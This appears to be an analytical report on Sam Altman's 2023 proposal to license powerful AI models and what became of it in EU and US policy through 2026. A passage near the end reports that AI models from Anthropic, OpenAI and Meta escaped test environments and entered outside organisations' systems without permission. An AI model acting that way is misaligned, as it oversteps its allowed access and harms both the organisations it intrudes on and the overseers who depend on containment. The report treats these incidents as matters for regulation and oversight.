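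The United Arab Emirates is an autocracy that tightly controls speech, and Euronews cited rights groups' warnings that it regularly uses spyware against activists and journalists. One of the speakers who opened for Altman came from a company that is part of G42, a technology group with ties to the country's national security adviser. "We will be central to AI regulation globally," the speaker told the audience. OpenAI's proposed agency would deal only with existential risk, leaving governments to regulate their own censorship and most of their own surveillance.

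On 10 June Altman spoke by video link to a conference in Beijing, where Hinton also spoke. In his Senate testimony, the first danger of regulation he had named was that China might get ahead. Zheng reports in *OpenAI's CEO Sam Altman calls on China to help shape AI safety* that he told Chinese researchers "the stakes for global cooperation have never been higher" and called on their country to help make AI safe. An international agency could not do the job he had described without China, so he had to invite it at some point. But the researchers he was addressing could not commit their government to anything.

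Two days later, Altman told students in Tokyo that he had begun the trip "sceptical" about getting global cooperation on existential risk in the short term but was now "quite optimistic we can get it done", Nussey and Bateman reported. What Sánchez, Herzog and Al Olama had said gave him some grounds for optimism. Yet the Spanish, British and Israeli accounts of his meetings record no offer to accept inspectors, and OpenAI claimed only that policymakers were "supportive of exploring a global framework" in its own summary of the tour. At a G7 summit three years later, Altman was still suggesting an international forum on standards, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026).

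### The threat to leave Europe

The European Union had the most advanced AI legislation of the places Altman visited, and he criticized it. The draft AI Act set duties according to risk. Developers of "high risk" systems would have to meet requirements for transparency, traceability and human oversight. ChatGPT had surprised the drafters, because a general-purpose model has no single use whose risk they could assess.

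In May, members of the European Parliament (MEPs) agreed on a draft with separate rules for "foundation models", large models like GPT-4 that other companies can adapt for many purposes. Their makers would have to assess risks, prevent the models from generating illegal content, and disclose copyrighted training material. Some lawmakers had first wanted to ban training on copyrighted material altogether. Parliament still had to agree on a final text with the member states and the Commission, so the law could still class GPT-4 as high risk.

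That possibility was Altman's main objection when he spoke to reporters in London on 24 May. "If we can comply, we will, and if we can't, we'll cease operating," he said, adding that there were "technical limits to what's possible". Perrigo also reports that Altman called the law "not inherently flawed". Altman told Reuters that the draft "would be over-regulating, but we have heard it's going to get pulled back", according to The Star's *OpenAI CEO's threat to quit EU draws lawmaker backlash* (2023). He suggested that the EU could change its definition of general-purpose AI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has "no plans" to withdraw from EU, says Sam Altman* (2023).

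Thierry Breton, the EU's internal market commissioner, answered on Twitter that there was "no point in attempting blackmail", Courthouse News reported. He said the rules protected citizens and "cannot be bargained" (DW, *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation*, 2023). Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian MEP who was leading the drafting of the rules, did not expect them to be diluted "anytime soon" and invited Altman to put his concerns to Parliament. Two sources told Reuters that Altman had cancelled a visit to Brussels. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch MEP, said OpenAI's systems "aren't fit for the European market" if the company could not meet basic requirements on data, transparency, safety and security.

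On 26 May, two days after the threat, Altman tweeted that OpenAI was excited to keep operating in Europe and "of course" had "no plans to leave". Van Sparrentak still hoped that her colleagues would stand firm. Mukherjee and Coulter's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI says has no plans to leave Europe* quotes her as saying that "voluntary codes of conduct are not the European way".

In Abu Dhabi, Altman denied having made a threat and said he had meant only that OpenAI would not break a law it was unable to follow, Warner reported. His words in London allow that reading, since he had promised to try to comply first, and a company that cannot obey a law has to stop operating. But he was speaking during negotiations, and he also complained about the draft and predicted that the EU would soften it, so Breton reasonably took his words as pressure. The pressure was not very credible, as Nils Rauer, a technology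 lawyer, pointed out, because OpenAI could hardly give up a market of nearly 500 million people. Breton and Altman met in San Francisco in June and discussed watermarks for AI-generated content. Altman now said he appreciated the EU's serious approach, according to The Decoder's *Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg and OpenAI CEO Sam Altman support EU AI*.

### What OpenAI had asked of the EU in 2022

On 20 June TIME magazine published documents about OpenAI's earlier dealings with EU officials, which it had obtained from the Commission through freedom of information requests. Perrigo (2023) reported that three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022 and worried that the Act would class general-purpose systems as high risk. A Commission source recalled that the company "did not tell us what good regulation should look like". In September OpenAI sent a seven-page white paper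 with specific requests:

- The law should not treat general-purpose models as high risk by default. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," the company wrote, though customers could use it in high-risk ways.
- Lawmakers should drop an amendment that would class a system as high risk if its text or images could pass for authentic human work. OpenAI thought that labelling AI-generated content would be enough.
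- Some uses in education and employment, such as drafting exam questions for a person to select from, should escape the high-risk category.
- Developers should be able to update a model quickly for safety reasons without first going through a long official assessment.

The text that Parliament approved on 14 June 2023 met the first two requests. It did not treat general-purpose models as inherently high risk, and it omitted the amendment. On the third, Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now said that an exemption added after the white paper "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights said, "They got what they asked for." This does not prove that OpenAI caused the changes, because Microsoft and Google had also lobbied for looser rules on general-purpose systems. Parliament also imposed new duties on foundation models, a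 category that OpenAI told TIME it had supported.

OpenAI replied that it had sent the paper at the request of policymakers, that the Act had "evolved substantially" since then, and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI. Leufer thought OpenAI was contradicting itself by boasting to politicians about its safety measures but refusing when they proposed to make those measures a legal minimum. The company could answer that it wanted strict rules only for models much stronger than GPT-3. That would be consistent with what Altman told the Senate, but OpenAI's arguments in Brussels and Washington rested on different principles. In Brussels, it argued that the risk from the models it was already selling came from how customers used them, which is close to IBM's case for precision regulation. Altman's argument in Washington was about models OpenAI had yet to build. He said that a sufficiently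 capable model was dangerous in itself and that the government should regulate its developer.

### General-purpose models in the final Act

The dispute over general-purpose models lasted until the end of the negotiations. Fortune (2023) reported that in November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for these models. OpenAI's board had just dismissed Altman, and Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, took the upheaval as proof that Europe could not rely on "voluntary agreements brokered by visionary leaders".

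The EU adopted the Act in 2024, and its binding duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. The law does not class these models as high risk by default, so OpenAI kept what it had asked for in 2022. A company that builds a high-risk product on a model, such as a tool for screening job applicants, must meet the high-risk requirements for that product. The model's developer must also write technical documentation, give information to the companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers are exempt from some of these duties.

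Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic, to train it. The Commission can also designate a model because of its capabilities, and a developer whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that it does not belong in the group. Developers in this group must test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. They do not need a licence before release, though the Commission can order them to restrict or withdraw a model afterwards. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute above the threshold. If they are right, the EU's strictest rules for general-purpose models can apply to models trained with less compute than GPT-4, which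 Altman had told senators needed no licence.

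## What became of the licensing proposal, July 2023 to December 2026

The United States never adopted the licence Altman requested in May 2023. The other parts of his proposal, tests for dangerous capabilities and audits by independent experts, reappeared several times over the next three and a half years, usually as voluntary promises. By 2025 Altman was arguing against requiring government approval before release.

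### The July commitments and the Blumenthal-Hawley framework

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to test new models before release, partly with outside experts, for dangers that included help with biological weapons and the ability to self-replicate, both examples Altman had given the senators. The promise covered only models more powerful than those already on the market, so GPT-4 was exempt, as it would have been under his plan. The commitments included much of the testing Altman had proposed, but the companies chose their own outside testers and nobody had the power to stop a release.

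Blumenthal called the commitments "unspecific and unenforceable" at a hearing four days later, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *US Senate Hearing on Oversight of AI* (2023). He wanted licences for high-risk development, with testing and audits by third parties or, preferably, by a new agency. Yoshua Bengio also recommended licences and independent audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Future is Here* (2023). Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted models to pass mandatory tests before release, but warned that the science of testing was "in its infancy". He said developers could not easily find all of a model's bad behaviour without first releasing it widely, which creates the risk. An agency that relied on such tests might license a dangerous model without knowing it.

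On 8 September Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework for a law that came closer to Altman's plan than any later proposal. An independent oversight body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models or used AI in high-risk situations such as facial recognition. To keep a licence, a company would have to manage risks, test before release and report harmful incidents. The body could also audit applicants. The framework included all three parts of Altman's proposal, but its auditors would work for the regulator, while Altman had wanted them to be independent of it.

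The framework was also tougher on OpenAI than Altman's version. The senators cited GPT-4, which his plan exempted, as an example of a model that would need a licence. They included Hawley's proposal to let injured people sue, and proposed strict conflict-of-interest rules for the oversight body's staff to guard against regulatory capture.

### Biden's executive order

Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the Commerce Department, explain how it protected the model from theft, and hand over its safety test results. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³ operations.

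A leading AI chip of 2023 could perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At full speed, 10,000 of them would have needed almost four months to reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and longer in practice because chips run well below full speed. The threshold was ten times the one the EU later chose for systemic risk. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at around a fifth of the 10²⁶ threshold, so the rule was aimed at the next generation of models, as Altman had wanted.

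The order required a company to report its test results, but not to obtain a licence, reach a pass mark or hire an independent auditor. This was close to the "registration" that Altman had offered as an alternative to licensing in his prepared testimony. A president can cancel a predecessor's executive order without asking Congress, and Trump did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

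### Why Congress passed no licensing law

In July 2023 Hawley complained that senators talked a great deal about controlling large technology companies but made "absolutely zero movement" towards a vote, according to Digital Watch. AI legislation followed the same pattern. In May 2024 a bipartisan group led by Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, published a plan for AI legislation. It called for at least $32 billion a year in research spending, left most regulation to Senate committees, and did not endorse a licensing agency.

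In August 2024 OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, the strongest state bill of that year. The bill would have made developers of the largest models write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors every year, but it would not have required a licence. OpenAI argued that such rules belonged in federal law. That was consistent with Altman's request to the Senate, but Congress had no comparable bill close to passing, so in practice OpenAI was opposing the only audit requirement close to becoming law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

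Republicans won the White House and the Senate that November, and Ted Cruz of Texas became chair of the Senate Commerce Committee. He thought even government guidance on AI was "a wolf in sheep's clothing", and he blamed regulation for Europe's weak technology industry. Brian Schatz of Hawaii, a Democrat who wanted guardrails, said in May 2025 that nobody "even on this side of the dais" was proposing European-style preapproval. His remark is good evidence that licensing had lost its supporters on the committee that would probably have handled it.

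Blumenthal and Hawley still supported the licensing proposal. In September 2025 they introduced a bill to bar developers from releasing the most powerful models before taking part in an Energy Department testing programme, but Congress did not pass it. The White House's own plan for legislation, summarised in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), would override state AI laws and create no new regulatory bodies, ruling out a licensing agency of the kind Altman had described to Kennedy.

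### Altman's return to the Senate

Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Cruz, on 8 May 2025, at a hearing on how the United States could stay ahead of China. The committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025) is the official record of his testimony.

| Subject | May 2023 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | "the regulatory pressure should be on us", on Google and on the few other leaders | "some policy is good", but it is "easy for it to go too far" |
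| Approval before release | Asked about licences: "Yes. We've been calling for this" | Asked about prior approval: "I think that would be disastrous" |
| China | Rules might slow American industry until "China or somebody else makes faster progress" | The American lead is "not a huge amount of time", so regulation must not "slow us down" |

Cruz had asked a loaded question about a "heavy handed" approval process. He compared it to the EU's, although the EU AI Act contains no such requirement for general-purpose models. Altman did not answer that a narrow licence for the strongest models would be different. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, reports that Altman called proposals for developers to vet their systems before release "disastrous". That overstates the change, because Cruz had asked about government approval, and Altman did not argue against companies testing their own models.

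He had also changed his mind about who should write the standards. In 2023 he wanted a range of experts and organisations to write them and an agency to enforce them. He was now "nervous about standards being set too early", and preferred the industry to work them out before a government body adopted them. When Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology needed to set standards, the other three witnesses said yes, but Altman said, "I do not think we need it. It can be helpful."

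Schatz asked Altman whether self-regulation was enough. Altman said no, but added that "as I have learned more about how the world works", he had become more afraid of regulation going too far. This was the closest he came to explaining his new position, and he did not say what he had learned. Competition with China cannot fully explain the change, since he had raised the same danger in 2023 while still asking for licences.

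Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*, points instead to changes at OpenAI. By the summer of 2024, half of the staff who worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left, including Ilya Sutskever. By the time of the 2025 hearing, nearly a fifth of employees worked in sales. OpenAI was also leading Stargate, a $500 billion data centre project it had announced alongside Trump. With those commitments, OpenAI had more to lose from a delayed release than it did in 2023.

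Microsoft changed its position too. It had called for licences in 2023, but its vice chair, Brad Smith, now sat beside Altman and warned against "preapproval requirements". Both companies changed direction together under a new president who opposed regulation, which suggests that politics mattered at least as much as anything Altman had learned.

His written answers after the hearing were careful. When Schatz asked whether OpenAI still kept the commitments it had made to Biden, the company replied that it "continues to prioritize" safe and transparent development, without confirming that it still kept them. Asked the same about promises it had made at a 2024 international summit in Seoul, it said it remained committed to them.

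### The sworn statements of 2023

Altman's statement about equity was incomplete when he made it. He held no shares in OpenAI directly, but OpenAI said in its own account of its structure that he had an indirect interest, through a small investment made by a fund of Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run. Until 2024 he was also the legal owner of the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in other AI companies, though OpenAI said he had no financial interest in it.

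Altman's larger financial interests were outside OpenAI. He chaired and had invested heavily in Helion, a nuclear fusion company. Six days before the 2023 hearing, Helion agreed to sell electricity to Microsoft. Growth in AI raises demand for electricity, so he could profit from the industry without owning any of OpenAI. OpenAI discussed giving him a stake in 2024, but he received none when the company restructured in October 2025.

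Altman's statement that a nonprofit governed OpenAI was legally accurate, and six months later the nonprofit's board used its power to dismiss him. Almost all employees threatened to leave, many for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had voted against him then left the board. In practice, the nonprofit could not remove OpenAI's chief executive against the wishes of the staff and investors.

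In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring in which its nonprofit would give up control of the business. It dropped that part of the plan on 5 May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and Altman assured senators that month that the nonprofit would stay in charge. In October the business became a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh its mission alongside its shareholders' interests. The nonprofit kept about 26 per cent of the shares and the right to appoint the board, while Microsoft held about 27 per cent. The restructuring also removed the cap on investors' profits. Altman had accurately described the cap to the Senate in 2023 as a binding legal commitment, but it bound OpenAI only until the company changed its structure.

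Altman's statement that OpenAI had no advertising business was also true at the time, and he told Booker that he "wouldn't say never". In February 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT for American users of its free and cheapest paid plans. It said that advertisers would not influence answers or see conversations, but it matched advertisements to the subject of a conversation and, for users who allowed personalisation, to their past chats. This targeting is hard to reconcile with what Altman told Hawley about not building profiles of users, although he was describing the company's practice in 2023.

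Altman's statement about GPT-5 is harder to judge from outside. He said in May 2023 that OpenAI was not training the model and had no plans to do so in the next six months. Three days before those six months ended, the Financial Times published an interview in which he said the company was working on GPT-5. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had started a training run in mid-2023 that also tested a design for its next major model, known internally as Orion. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5, and GPT-5 followed in August 2025. Altman's statement was therefore probably accurate, but any senator who took it to mean that OpenAI had stopped preparing stronger models would have been wrong.

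### OpenAI's position in 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that restored part of what he had revoked. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026), developers could submit their most advanced models for a government review of national security risks up to 30 days before release. Newsday (2026) reports that participation was voluntary. The order kept safety tests, now with government involvement, but left out licences.

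This suited Altman, who two days later was urging lawmakers to reject mandatory approvals and fund testing by the Commerce Department, according to *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026). So he had meant his answer to Cruz a year earlier, rather than misspeaking or being polite to a hostile chairman.

Later that month he joined the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other AI companies at a working lunch with G7 leaders in Évian, France. "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine," he told them, according to Axios' *New global order*. He called for an international forum to set testing standards, analyse risks impartially and help countries cooperate, and added that OpenAI "will be governed by the laws of the United States". In 2023 he had wanted an international agency that could inspect systems and restrict their release, but the forum would have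 neither power.

OpenAI's position on domestic law hardened over the summer, as several companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models had reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta also disclosed testing incidents, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. These events resemble Altman's 2023 example of a dangerous capability, a model escaping to other computers. Because they happened during testing, a government check just before release would have come too late. Altman's original proposal would have been better suited to them because it covered development as well as release.

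Altman told reporters in Washington on 29 July that he supported federal legislation, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Voices Support for Federal AI Guardrails During DC Visit* (2026). In September OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory rules based on capability thresholds, including independent assessment, incident reporting and "pre-deployment evaluation gates" (Stanciuc, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, 2026). The company also endorsed the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would require developers to submit their technology to outside safety reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

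A gate is a check that a model must pass before release. If a government agency decided which models passed, the gate would in effect be a licence, which Altman had told Congress in June to reject. If independent assessors decided, OpenAI would be asking for two of the three parts of its 2023 proposal, the tests and the audits, this time for models that already existed. The second reading fits better with OpenAI's support for the FRONTIER Act.

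Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman: OpenAI won’t wait for Congress to slow AI down* that Altman also said OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress, and that pacing was not the same as stopping. Aronoff (2026) objected in *Sam Altman’s Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction* to the attention such remarks receive, arguing that technology executives benefit when the public discusses their opinions and moral character instead of how to regulate their companies. Altman's record partly supports her. He had reversed his view of prior approval since 2023, and during that time no federal law required OpenAI to pass a safety test. But her criticism applies less to the September requests, which were about regulation and specific enough for Congress to act on.

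### The White House accord and the auditors

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed for the company. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Altman was giving the keynote at OpenAI's developer conference that day. While he spoke, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

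The companies agreed to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls would monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including biological, chemical and cybersecurity risks.
2. An internal team would check that those controls worked.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator would check them too.
4. An independent committee of the board would receive reports from all of these people and make sure that the company fixed any problems.

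The accord kept the independent audit and, through the monitoring of dangerous capabilities, part of the safety tests. It created no licence or legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding", and the text left open whether the measures would later become law. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a poll taken that month in which 73 per cent of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. It also reports that Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. The gift does not prove that OpenAI bought lenient terms, but it is a reason to give less weight to the company's view on whether voluntary rules are enough.

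Officials met the companies again on 3 December to set dates. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's xAI, agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and would "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) also reports the January dates.

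The auditors will therefore start work up to a month before there are agreed standards to check against, and the companies will write those standards. Under the accord, an auditor's report goes to a committee of the company's own board, whereas under Altman's 2023 plan a company could have lost its licence over a bad report.
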